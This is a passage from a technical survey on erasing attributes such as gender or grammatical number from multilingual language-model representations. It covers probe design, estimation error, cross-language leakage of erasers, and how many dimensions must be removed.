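A retrained probe therefore needs only to raise its bias by w·u to reproduce every decision it made before the edit. A neural network can do the same with the biases of its first layer. The 50-point drop measures how far the vectors moved across a fixed boundary. The exception is consistent with this, since subtracting the Spanish mean pushes vectors away from whichever region the frozen probe assigned to Spanish. Some accuracies also rose. For example, subtracting the Ukrainian mean raised accuracy on one verb feature by 33 points in languages whose value for that feature differs from Ukrainian's. Choenni and Shutova suggest that the edit reduced noise, but a shift towards the correct side of the boundary would have the same effect.

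They also subtracted each language's own mean from its vectors, and the frozen probe fell to chance in every language. The bias argument does not apply here, because different vectors are subtracted from languages with different labels. Every language ends up with a mean of zero, so every class does too. The feature is therefore linearly guarded on those sentences, and a new linear probe would also have failed.

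The study also differs from a test of gender or number in that every Spanish sentence has the same label, so a probe trained on Spanish alone would have no classes to distinguish. Recovery within a single held-out language is therefore undefined for features whose label is constant within a language.

### When a frozen probe is useful

After a projection, a frozen probe from the source language can be uninformative. INLP's projection P removes each vector's component along the weights w of every classifier it trains, so w·Px = 0 for any vector x in any language. An English classifier from the INLP run will therefore give a constant output on erased French vectors, however much gender they still contain. The same is true of a least-squares probe applied after LEACE, if both were fitted on the same English data. Both probes fail in French because of the algebra, so their failure is not evidence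 that gender was erased there.

A probe trained on French before the erasure is a little more informative, but it too may fail only because the erasure moved the vectors. Before any erasure, a frozen probe is the right way to measure probe transfer, though it can score below its floor if the attribute's direction is reversed in the other language.

Frozen probes also show whether a detector already in use still works. Fel and colleagues order such checks by how much of the original detector may change. They first reuse the same direction, then retrain a linear probe, then a nonlinear one, then move to another layer, and finally to another model. In one experiment, they trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with a penalty against sycophancy (giving in when a user wrongly objects). The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, while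 a new linear probe stayed perfect throughout.

The retrained probe is the relevant one for leakage. He et al. describe an attacker who knows the attribute for some of the released vectors and wants to infer it for the rest. This attacker can train a probe directly on the erased vectors, without access to the eraser or any earlier probe.

### What a retrained linear probe can show

If a new linear probe has a lower cross-entropy loss on new French data than the best constant guess, the French class means still differ after erasure, and the attribute is linearly readable. A probe's failure to beat that guess is weaker evidence that the attribute is gone, because the probe may have had too few examples to find a small difference, or the attribute may remain in a nonlinear form.

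A probe can succeed either because the French attribute direction differs from the English one or because there was too little English data to estimate the English direction accurately. The size of the second effect can be predicted.

The eraser removes the difference between the class means in its fitting sample, and this difference is never exactly the true one. Suppose the sample has n examples, half in each class, and the vectors have d coordinates, scaled and rotated so that within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

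1. Each class mean comes from n/2 examples, so its error has a variance of 2/n per coordinate.
2. The difference between the two means has an error variance of 4/n per coordinate.
3. Summed over d coordinates, the expected squared error is 4d/n.
4. Almost all of this error is at right angles to the true direction, because only one of the d dimensions lies along it. The eraser therefore points slightly the wrong way, and leaves a squared difference of about 4d/n between the class means of new data.

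The last step assumes a strong attribute, one whose squared difference before erasure is much larger than 4d/n.

If both classes also follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best possible linear probe has an accuracy of Φ(√(d/n)) on new balanced data, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. For 768 dimensions, the width of mBERT's vectors, this is 61% with 10,000 examples and 53.5% with 100,000. For the 4,096 dimensions common in larger models, it is still 58% with 100,000 examples. An actual probe does worse because it has to learn the remaining direction from its own sample. With 768 dimensions and an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples, a probe trained on 10,000 new examples would score about 58% instead of 61%.

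The leakage appears in French even if the French and English directions coincide, because the eraser then misses both by the same angle. A French score of 58% could therefore arise with no difference between the languages. One check is to compare the French score with the diagonal cell, measured on new English data after the same eraser. Another is to refit the eraser on half of the English data. The part of the squared difference that comes from estimation error should roughly double, while the part that comes from a real mismatch between the languages should hardly change.

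### How a nonlinear probe recovers what a linear one cannot

Classes with equal means can still differ in any other property. For example, a coordinate might follow a normal distribution centred on zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for singular nouns and 2 for plural nouns. A logistic regression fitted to the optimum gives this coordinate zero weight and scores 50% on balanced data.

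A probe that can use the distance from zero does better. The two curves cross at −1.36 and 1.36, and between those points a noun is more likely to be singular. The rule "singular if the absolute value is below 1.36" is right for 83% of singular nouns and 50% of plural ones, or 66% overall.

Small differences like this add up. If ten independent coordinates all have the same difference in spread, a rule based on the sum of their squares is right 93% of the time. A model's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so a faint difference in each may be enough to recover the attribute.

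The classes can also differ in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have the same means and spreads in both classes, but a correlation of 0.8 for singular nouns and −0.8 for plural ones. Neither coordinate alone distinguishes the classes, but the sign of their product identifies the class correctly 80% of the time.

Fel and colleagues found a pattern of this second kind in their experiment with birds on land and water backgrounds. Their test set included each of 256 birds on both backgrounds, so the bird could not indicate the background. After LEACE, the original background direction had an AUROC of only 0.44, but nonlinear probes still detected the background almost perfectly, because the vectors for the two backgrounds spread in different directions. Even a nonlinear probe given only the two directions of greatest variation reached 0.842.

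*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasure on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, whose weights, unlike DINOv2's, stayed fixed. The three attributes erased from the models' middle layers were the gender of the person in a biography, whether an answer was sycophantic, and whether it was safe. After LEACE, a new neural-network probe beat the majority-class floor by an average of 18.6 percentage points across the 39 combinations of model and attribute.

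They then also removed the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differed most. The average advantage fell to 8.9 points, which suggests that about half of the recovery relied on differences in spread or correlation like those in the worked examples. The advantage varied widely between attributes, since linear erasure had already been enough for sycophancy.

### A set of probes

A single type of nonlinear probe is not enough. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested a simplified version of their own eraser, a single network trained in one step. On the erased vectors, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, ordinary small neural networks) scored at chance, but a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scored about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions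 and retrained the MLPs, they matched the SVM, so the attribute had been present all along and the first MLPs had not learned to detect it.

An RBF-kernel SVM scores a new vector x by its similarity to labelled examples x′, computed as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The larger γ is, the more the decision depends on the closest examples. Unlike an MLP, the SVM has no random starting point that can lead training to a poor solution. A nearest-neighbour probe is simpler still because it has no optimisation that could fail. It assigns the most common label among the few closest training vectors, but distances become less informative when many dimensions are irrelevant.

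A reasonable set for a recovery test has four members:

| Probe | What it can use | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Differences between class means | Strength of regularisation |
| MLPs with one, two and four hidden layers | Differences in spread, correlation and more complex patterns | Learning rate, width, random start |
| RBF-kernel SVM | Similarity to labelled examples | γ and the penalty for errors |
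| Nearest neighbours | Labels of the closest examples | Number of neighbours, distance measure |

Akbari and colleagues used a two-layer MLP with three random starts and an SVM with seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies. This set recovered more of the attribute than either an MLP with five hidden layers or random forests, which combine many decision trees. Greater depth therefore does not make up for using only one kind of probe.

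Distances depend on scale, so it's worth standardising the vectors before training an SVM or a nearest-neighbour probe. Reducing the dimensions helped the MLPs, and it takes little extra effort to also train a version of each probe on a few dozen principal components. The standardisation may use French means and variances, because the probe represents someone who has French data. Only the eraser is restricted to source-language data.

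Choosing the best of several probes by their test scores biases the result upward. With 2,000 balanced test items, the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the highest of ten independent scores would be about 1.7 points above chance on average. Researchers should choose the strongest probe on the selection data and score it once on the test data. They should report its score next to that of logistic regression to show how much of the recovery is nonlinear.

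Every language needs the same set of probes and the same number of tuning runs. Otherwise French could appear to leak more than Turkish only because it was tested with more probes or tuning runs. The score before erasure, which enters the denominator of residual recovery, should come from the same set of probes.

When every probe scores near chance, the researcher needs to know what those probes could have detected. Akbari and colleagues checked accuracy on the training data and found that, by the end of their full method, even the MLP with five hidden layers was near chance on the examples it had trained on. This is stronger evidence that the attribute has been erased than a low test score is, but a network can also fail on its training data because the optimiser got stuck. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher can plant a signal, for example by doubling the values of ten unrelated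 coordinates for plural nouns only, and train the probes again. If they miss that signal, their failure on the original vectors is only weak evidence of erasure.

### Memorised words and correlated labels

A flexible probe can score well without finding any general encoding of the attribute. For example, the word "houses" is always plural, so a probe that recognises the word can correctly label it as plural. If the same words occur in the training and test data, the probe may have memorised which words are singular and which are plural.

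The control task, which gives each word a fixed random label, measures how well a probe can score by memorising words. Suppose an MLP scores 85% on grammatical number and 80% on the control task, while a smaller one scores 80% and 55%. The smaller probe provides better evidence that the vectors encode number, because memorisation accounts for less of its score. The control task has to use the erased vectors, since erasure may change how easy words are to recognise. A simpler safeguard is to use different words in the training and test data.

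How much a probe's memorisation matters depends on the purpose of the test. Memorisation undermines the claim that French has its own encoding of number. In a privacy test, it should count as recovering the attribute, because an attacker who can recognise a name from a vector can look up the person's gender.

Description length offers a different guard against memorisation. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In a common version, each label in the first small block takes one bit. A probe trained on that block then predicts the next one, and each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. The probe then trains on both blocks and predicts a third, and so on. Memorising past labels shortens the description only if it helps predict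 new ones, and a probe that needs many examples produces a longer description because its early predictions are poor. A longer description therefore suggests better erasure.

Probe accuracy and description length can rank erasers differently. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compares its eraser, LEOPARD, with an earlier method, FaRM, on gender in English biographies. Probe accuracy was 54.1% after LEOPARD and 58.8% after FaRM, which favours LEOPARD. But the description lengths were 193.5 and 236.9 kilobits, which favours FaRM, because a longer description means gender is harder to extract.

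Both numbers are correct, but their tweet data show a weakness in description length. The set has 176,000 tweets in two equal groups, so one bit per label would total 176 kilobits. The reported lengths after erasure range from 309 to 336 kilobits. A probe can exceed one bit per label only by being confidently wrong, so part of those lengths probably reflects overconfident probes rather than missing information. It helps to report the description length of a constant guess next to each result.

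A probe can also recover the attribute through something correlated with it, which He and colleagues call imputation. They give its limit for a two-valued label. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset work in caring professions, knowing only whether someone works in one allows an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference, or 0.60. Vectors that still encode profession can therefore reveal gender even after every other trace of it is gone. If gender and profession are more strongly linked in the French data than in the English, recovery would be higher in French for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes gender. Training a probe to predict gender from the profession labels alone shows how large this effect is in each language.

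### Erasers that target nonlinear recovery

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also try to defeat nonlinear probes. **LEOPARD** is the closest to the linear erasers because it is an orthogonal projection. It searches for a subspace in which the whole distributions of the classes match, not only their means. Its best version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it with MLP probes on BERT vectors of English biographies. Keeping 50 of the 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to 54.1%, with a floor of 53.5%, but it also reduced accuracy at predicting a person's profession from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%.

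**Obliviator**, Akbari and colleagues' method, passes the vectors through a series of small networks. Each network reduces a measure of statistical dependence between vector and attribute that is zero only when the two are independent. On English biographies and tweets, it brought the strongest of the ten probes close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above. Obliviator is the best-tested of the three methods because this result held for an SVM as well as MLPs.

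**MANCE** edits the vectors in small steps. It trains an MLP to predict the attribute, then moves each vector in the direction that weakens the prediction, but only along directions in which nearby unedited vectors also vary. After some rounds, it trains a new MLP and continues. Avitan and colleagues compared methods under a limit on how much accuracy could be lost on another label, such as profession. With a limit of 3 points, recovery was 4.0 points above the floor for Obliviator and 0.0 for the strongest version of MANCE, which met the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations. But they measured recovery with only one type of MLP. Because an SVM reached 80% in the case where MLPs scored at chance, MANCE needs to be tested with other probes before this result counts as complete erasure.

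Erasure methods are still getting better at preserving other information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute, together with a decoder that must rebuild the original vector from that output and the attribute's label, which forces the encoder to keep everything else. On BERT representations of biographies, they preserved about 74% accuracy on profession when gender accuracy was about 56%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. They prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence guarantee erasure against any probe, but note that training on finite data may not achieve either.

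None of these four studies tested a held-out language. Their text data are English biographies, American tweets, lists of English word vectors and English prompts or answers. In the closest experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the make-up of the fitting data while erasing race, inferred from dialect, from tweets labelled happy or sad. When race was evenly spread over the two moods, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% once race accuracy had dropped to 55%. With an 80:20 imbalance, sentiment accuracy was 57.8%. The outcome depends on the make-up of the sample, but the experiment did not fit an eraser on one population and apply it to another.

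The methods would also differ in how they carry over to French. LEOPARD is a fixed matrix, so anyone can calculate its effect on the French class means. Obliviator and the autoencoder are networks fitted only to English vectors, so their behaviour on vectors from another part of the space is hard to predict. MANCE looks up the neighbours of each vector it edits. English neighbours may be a poor guide to how French vectors vary, but if the neighbours are French, the eraser has used French data, although unlabelled, and French is no longer strictly held out.

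## Fitting the eraser on one language

A developer with labels in only one language can fit an eraser only on that language. The main direct evidence on how such an eraser performs in other languages is still the 2022 gender experiment by Gonen and colleagues, whose erasure scores appeared earlier in the sample results table. They also measured probe transfer, and those results seem to conflict with the erasure scores. A gender probe trained on one language works almost perfectly in the others, but an eraser fitted on that language removes little gender information from them.

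### Gender in mBERT

The biographies came from the English and multilingual BiasBios collections. Gonen and colleagues dropped professions with fewer than 500 biographies, which left 28 professions in English, 19 in French and 27 in Spanish. In each language, 65% of the biographies went to training, 10% to development and 25% to testing, with the professions spread evenly over the three parts.

To measure probe transfer, they trained a logistic regression on one language and applied it to the other two without adjusting its weights or threshold. To measure erasure, they ran 100 rounds of INLP on one language, using a linear support vector machine as the classifier, and projected the vectors of all three languages onto the resulting nullspace. They then trained a new logistic regression on each language's projected vectors. They chose 100 rounds because that was enough to remove gender from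 the source language in all three cases. The eraser therefore removes up to 100 of mBERT's 768 dimensions.

The table below covers the six combinations in which the source and test languages differ. All scores are accuracies in percent, and the last column shows the residual recovery calculated from them.

| Source → test language | Floor | Source probe, no erasure | New probe, no erasure | New probe after source eraser | Residual recovery |
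|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French → English | 53.7 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 96% |
| Spanish → English | 53.7 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 97% |
| English → French | 71.5 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 90% |
| Spanish → French | 71.5 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 89% |
| English → Spanish | 72.6 | 84.0 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 78% |
| French → Spanish | 72.6 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 76% |

The English eraser lowers probe accuracy by 2.9 points in Spanish and 2.7 in French. But the Spanish probe starts only 13.1 points above its floor, compared with 26.3 in French and 45.6 in English, so the eraser removes more than a fifth of the Spanish margin. Gonen and colleagues describe the effect across languages as virtually none, which fits English better than Spanish. The Spanish drop is too large to be noise, since the standard error of an accuracy near 83% is 0.35 points with about 11,700 test biographies.

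When accuracy is close to 100%, it also understates how much an eraser has removed, because a probe can lose much of its margin and still classify nearly everyone correctly. If a probe's outputs for women and men follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 99.3% in English means that the centres of the curves are 4.9 standard deviations apart. The French eraser lowers accuracy to 97.6%, which corresponds to a distance of 3.95 standard deviations. That is 80% of the original distance, although residual recovery is 96%.

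The same calculation, adjusted for the unequal numbers of women and men, suggests that an eraser from another language leaves 80% to 85% of the separation between them in all six combinations. So the apparent ranking, with English leaking most and Spanish least, may come mostly from the scale. The calculation is rough, because real outputs may not follow bell curves, and errors in the Spanish labels would lower the Spanish accuracies whatever the vectors contain.

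Some of that may not be specific to gender. The published accuracies are not compared with those from a random projection of the same size. If the vectors were scattered evenly in all directions, removing 100 random dimensions out of 768 would shrink the distance by about 7% on average.

The languages must differ in how their vectors encode gender, because a shortage of fitting data can't explain why so much gender remained. The English eraser used about 166,000 training biographies, and the French eraser used about 28,000. By the formula Φ(√(d/n)) from the discussion of probes, estimation error alone would let a new probe reach about 53% accuracy on balanced data for English and 57% for French. That formula describes an eraser that removes a single direction, and 100 rounds of INLP should leave less gender than that. The observed accuracies are much higher than these estimates.

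Gonen and colleagues also trained probes for profession, which show how much other information each eraser removed. An eraser fitted on the test language lowered profession accuracy by 1.8 points in English, 4.8 in French and 6.0 in Spanish. An eraser fitted on another language lowered it by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Gonen and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the correlation between gender and profession, since removing gender also removes a clue to a person's job. An eraser fitted on another language leaves most of the gender information in place, so most of that clue remains.

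### Why a probe transfers when an eraser does not

Let u be a vector of length 1 along the source language's attribute direction, and let d be the difference between the class means in the held-out language. Any such d splits into two parts:

d = (u·d)u + d⊥

The first part lies along u, and d⊥ is at right angles to it. A source probe that computes u·x responds only to the first part. An eraser that removes u deletes the first part but leaves d⊥, which a new probe can use. If the eraser removes several directions, d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to all of them.

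For example, take vectors with three coordinates and two equally common classes. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The difference between the class means is (3, 1, 0) in the source language and (3, 0, 1) in the held-out language, so the languages share a large component and each has a small one of its own. INLP, SAL and LEACE would all remove the direction (3, 1, 0).

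1. Each difference has a length of √10, or 3.16, and their dot product is 9. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 9/10, or 0.9.
2. The best probe trained on the held-out language puts its threshold midway between two classes that are 3.16 standard deviations apart. Its accuracy is Φ(3.16/2), or 94%.
3. Along the source direction, the held-out classes are 9/√10, or 2.85, apart. With its threshold moved to the midpoint between them, the source probe has an accuracy of Φ(2.85/2), or 92%.
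4. The eraser subtracts the part of (3, 0, 1) that lies along (3, 1, 0). This leaves (3, 0, 1) − 0.9 × (3, 1, 0) = (0.3, −0.9, 1), which has a length of 1.38.
5. A new probe trained on the erased vectors has an accuracy of Φ(1.38/2), or 75%.

The source probe loses 2 points when applied to the other language, while the eraser leaves a residual recovery of 57%. Step 3 moves the threshold because a whole language's vectors may be shifted along the source direction. The probes in mBERT worked without this correction, so the shift between these three languages must be small in that direction.

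In general, if the angle between the two directions is θ, the source probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes, and the eraser leaves a fraction sin θ. When θ is near zero, increasing it barely changes cos θ but raises sin θ steeply. In the next table, the length stays at √10 and the angle varies.

| Cosine between the directions | Source probe in held-out language | New probe after source eraser |
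|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.997 | 94% | 55% |
| 0.98 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 91% |
| 0 | 50% | 94% |

A new probe stays at or below 55% only if the cosine is about 0.997 or higher. The source probe scores 94% both at 0.997 and at 0.98, so high probe transfer is almost no evidence that an eraser will work.

Leakage also depends on how the held-out vectors scatter. Suppose their standard deviation along the third coordinate in the example is 0.2 instead of 1. The cosine is still 0.9, and the source probe still scores 92% because it doesn't use that coordinate. But a new probe trained after erasure now scores 99%, because the small difference that remains is five times as large as the scatter around it.

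The results for mBERT don't quite fit the simple version of the example, in which the scatter is even. In that version, cos θ and sin θ can't both exceed 0.71, so better transfer means weaker recovery after erasure. By the bell-curve calculation, the source probes in mBERT kept 79% to 90% of the distance between women and men, and erasure left 80% to 85% of it, even though INLP could remove up to 100 directions.

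Redundancy would explain this. Suppose English vectors encode gender in one coordinate, while French vectors encode it in that coordinate and in an exact copy. A probe trained on English then works perfectly on French, but after an eraser fitted on English deletes the first coordinate, a new probe trained on French can read gender from the copy just as well. Partial copies would have a weaker effect. Gendered word endings in French and Spanish might supply such a copy of the information in the pronouns. They can't be the full explanation, because erasers fitted on French or Spanish work just as poorly on English vectors.

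### Shared and language-specific directions

Gonen and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the languages share some gender directions, while others are specific to one language. A probe can transfer using a single shared direction, but an eraser fails if it misses any direction. They tested this explanation in three ways.

First, they measured how much the gender subspaces overlap. For English and French, they projected the English vectors onto the 100 directions that INLP had found in English, removed the 100 French directions from the result, and recorded how much variance was left. If the two languages used the same directions, no variance would be left. If the directions were unrelated, the French ones would remove about as much as 100 random directions, which remove 13% of the variance on average. The French directions removed more than the random ones, but far from all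 of the variance. The other two language pairs gave similar results.

The random directions are a fairly weak control, however. The English gender subspace contained much more variance than a random subspace of the same size. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this is because gender is prominent in biographies. But regularised classifiers tend to favour directions with high variance, whatever the labels are. Two INLP runs might therefore overlap more than random subspaces do, even if their labels were unrelated. Running INLP on French biographies with shuffled gender labels would show how much of the overlap arises this way.

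The second test, which compared individual classifiers, is more persuasive. INLP produces its classifiers in order, with the most accurate first. Gonen and colleagues calculated the cosine between each of the 100 English classifiers and each of the 100 French ones. The three highest values were for the first English and first French classifiers (0.777), the second of each (0.597) and the third of each (0.453). The average absolute cosine over all 10,000 pairs was 0.037.

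For comparison, two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.029, and the highest of 10,000 such values would be about 0.14. Chance is a poor explanation for the top three cosines, especially as they pair classifiers of the same rank. Most of the other pairs are nearly unrelated. Even 0.777 is far too low for erasure, because the first English direction accounts for only 60% of the squared length of the first French one, leaving 40% outside it.

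Finally, they applied each classifier in the INLP sequence to the other languages. The first two or three were about as accurate there as in the language they were trained on. Later classifiers still worked in their own language but did much worse in the others. This is consistent with the cosines and explains why the strongest direction alone transfers so well.

The evidence for partial sharing is good, but it doesn't establish that gender is encoded in a few shared directions plus many specific to each language. In the worked example, each language has only one gender direction, with a slight angle between the two, and the probe still transfers while the eraser fails. INLP may also exaggerate the difference between the later classifiers, because each is trained after earlier rounds have removed their directions, so a mismatch in the first round affects every later one. Both accounts predict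 leakage after erasure in a single language, but they imply different numbers of dimensions that an eraser would have to remove to cover several languages.

### Grammatical features in larger models

Research on newer models seems at first to point the other way. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied two models with 8 billion parameters each. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on text that was more than 90% English, while Cohere's Aya 23 was built to support 23 languages. The study covered those 23 languages, using Universal Dependencies labels for number, gender, tense and other categories.

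They trained a linear probe on the output of each model's middle layer for each combination of category and language. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. For each probe, they kept the 32 features they estimated had the most influence on its output.

The overlap of up to half mentioned earlier is the number of features two languages share divided by the number that appear in at least one of their sets. If each language has 32 features, an overlap of one half means they share about 21 and each has about 11 that the other lacks. Even in this best case, removing one language's top features would leave about a third of the other's in place.

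Brinkmann and colleagues then deleted the features they called multilingual, meaning those in the top set for at least two languages, and scored the probes again. Deleting all of these features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the quarter that were influential in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of what these probes use.

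This is strong evidence of shared encoding, but it does not test erasure in a held-out language, because the features came from the probes of every language, including those in which the deletion was scored. The probes were also frozen. A new probe might have found the same categories in the remaining features, or in the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, if that part was kept. To turn the study into a recovery test, one would choose features with the English probe alone, delete them, and train new probes in the other 22 languages.

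Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change translations between English, French, German and Turkish. While the model was translating, they set a single multilingual feature to an unusually high or low value. This often turned present tense into past or singular into plural, usually without affecting other grammatical categories. It worked less well for some categories, and they had to tune it separately for different categories and languages.

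Changing a translation, like probe transfer, needs only one shared direction with enough influence, whereas erasure needs every direction that encodes the attribute to be shared. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that interventions and edits made in one language might be expected to generalise to others. That may be right for edits meant to change behaviour, but the mBERT results give reason to doubt it for edits meant to make an attribute unreadable.

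### A shared subspace with different answers

Erasure might also work in a language where a probe fails. Suppose a model represents past, present and future tense as the corners of a triangle, and Turkish uses the same triangle as English but with each tense moved round by one corner. A probe trained on English would then mislabel every Turkish sentence. But an eraser fitted on English has to remove the whole plane of the triangle to make the three class means equal, and this also makes the Turkish means equal. The same happens for an attribute with two values if its direction is reversed in the other language.

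Training can produce something close to this, at least in a small artificial model. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer networks on two invented languages for arithmetic. Both languages describe addition with the numbers 0 to 112, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112. The languages share no symbols, and the training data contain no translations. Riemenschneider and Frank analysed 20 networks that had learned to add almost perfectly in both languages.

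The comparison used, for each language, the eight directions in which the average final vector varied most from answer to answer. The two sets of directions had an overlap of 0.944, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.211. Yet the vectors for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine of only 0.015. Using one language's output symbols to read answers computed in the other gave 1.1% accuracy, barely above the 0.9% expected by chance.

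Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If every number in one language is multiplied by 2, with wrapping, all the sums remain correct. There are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that preserve addition, so the network can add correctly without placing 5 in one language near 5 in the other. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained networks to pick the larger of two numbers, only one labelling remained possible, and the average cosine rose to 0.843.

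Probe transfer followed the same pattern. A linear classifier trained in one language to tell whether a sum was 0 was tested in the other. Its accuracy was 50%, which is chance, in networks trained on addition alone, and 76% in networks trained on addition and the larger-number task. In networks trained on addition and subtraction, a classifier for 0 transferred with 86% accuracy, while one for 1 stayed at chance. This is because any number minus itself is 0, so subtraction identifies 0 but no other number. Some values of an attribute may therefore transfer between languages while others may not.

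They also removed one language's eight directions while the network was answering in the other language. In the networks trained only on addition, this lowered accuracy by 98.9 percentage points. Removing eight directions taken from a separately trained network lowered it by only 0.1 points, so the damage was specific to the subspace the two languages shared. In these networks, an intervention fitted on one language worked almost completely in the other, although a probe did not transfer at all.

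It is less certain that this amounts to erasure. The network's output layer was frozen, so a new probe might still recover the answers. The overlap of 0.944 is an average cosine, and at that value a third of a direction's length remains after removal. The answers also occupied between eight and ten dimensions, so removing eight may have missed some. The experiment does show that probe transfer and the effect of an eraser have to be measured separately, since neither implies the other.

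Natural languages are probably better aligned than these invented ones. They share words and names, appear side by side in translated texts, and describe many more relations than addition. Gender in mBERT is clearly aligned across languages, because the probes transfer between them. The arithmetic case seems more relevant to attributes with many values, or to languages with little training data, for which Riemenschneider and Frank expect less reliable alignment.

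### Evidence from current models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the erasure experiment on a current language model. This would mean fitting an eraser on one language and training new probes for the same attribute in another. Several recent studies cover parts of this procedure.

There is good evidence that probes transfer between languages, at least for negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) trained probes to tell negative from affirmative sentences in models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the middle layers, the probes were perfectly accurate on the language they were trained on. Probes trained on one of the four languages also transferred with high accuracy to most of the others. By the geometry above, this transfer is compatible with anything from complete erasure to a great deal of leakage in the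 languages left out.

The closest work on erasure across languages is a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which applied erasers fitted on one language to biographies in others. They tested mBERT and seven newer models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, and measured the fairness gap in recognising professions rather than the accuracy of new gender probes. On average across the seven newer models in German and French, a SAL eraser fitted on the test language reduced the gap by about 2.0 percentage points, while one fitted on English reduced it by 0.3.

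Leakage would produce this pattern, but the fairness gap is not a sensitive measure of erasure. The English INLP eraser reduced the gap by only 0.2 points for mBERT on English biographies, where it should have worked best. Results also vary widely. The English SAL eraser reduced the French gap by 2.8 points in one Mistral model and increased it by 1.1 points in a small Llama model.

Studies that change a model's weights instead of its vectors find mixed results across languages. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) tested the question of shared encoding raised by Gonen and colleagues by editing models with prompts in one language and measuring gender bias in another. Stereotypes weakened across languages. German prompts, for example, produced the largest reduction in both German and Czech. For bias in the representations, though, the study recommends prompts in the language concerned.

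*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested unlearning of facts and stereotypes and found that the effects stayed mostly within the language used for unlearning, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Neither study trained new probes to recover an attribute from the edited models.

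## Deciding how many dimensions to remove

The English eraser in the mBERT experiment removed up to 100 of 768 dimensions, and a new probe could still read gender in French and Spanish. A larger eraser might have removed more of the gender information, but it would also have removed more of the other information. For linear probes, theory gives how many dimensions an eraser must remove when every language has labels, but not how many it must remove for a held-out language, so experimenters have to vary the number and measure the effect.

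### How many dimensions are enough

Linear guardedness requires all classes to have the same mean after erasure. Two means define a line, three define a plane, and k means lie in a flat space of at most k − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* proves that an eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when it sends every direction in that space to zero. The eraser therefore needs to remove one dimension for singular and plural, two for past, present and future, and at most 17 for 18 part-of-speech tags.

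Removing one dimension too few can leave much of the attribute readable. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tests erasers that use no labels, including one that deletes the directions in which document vectors vary most. On a collection in three languages, a linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.906 after one direction was deleted, but only 0.634 after two. The right document also appeared among the first ten search results 96.8% of the time instead of 89.7%. Three languages have three means, which differ along at most two directions, and this would explain why deleting the second direction mattered so much.

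When several languages have labels, each has its own space of up to k − 1 dimensions. An eraser that guards m languages separately must remove all of these spaces, which takes at most m(k − 1) dimensions. That maximum is three for gender in English, French and Spanish, and 204 for 18 part-of-speech tags in 12 languages, which is more than a quarter of mBERT's dimensions.

Fewer dimensions need to be removed if languages share directions. To estimate how many, a researcher can put the mean differences of all the languages side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, which show how much each additional dimension contributes. Sampling error keeps the small singular values above zero. If two languages have the same true direction and n examples each, the square of the second singular value would still be about 4d/n in the scaled coordinates used earlier for estimation error, or 0.31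 with 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples per language.

All these limits apply to linear probes and languages with labels. Erasing the attribute from a held-out language may require removing a dimension that none of the source languages use, and choosing more dimensions from source data won't necessarily find it.

### Why INLP removes more

INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually differs from the direction between the class means. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed numbers, S and N. The sign of S is the attribute, and N is noise. Suppose the representation has the coordinates S + N and N.

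1. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly. Its weights are (1, −1).
2. INLP removes that direction. The vectors now vary only along (1, 1), where their position depends on S + 2N.
3. A new classifier can still guess the sign of S from S + 2N, with 65% accuracy.
4. INLP removes this direction too, and nothing is left of the representation.

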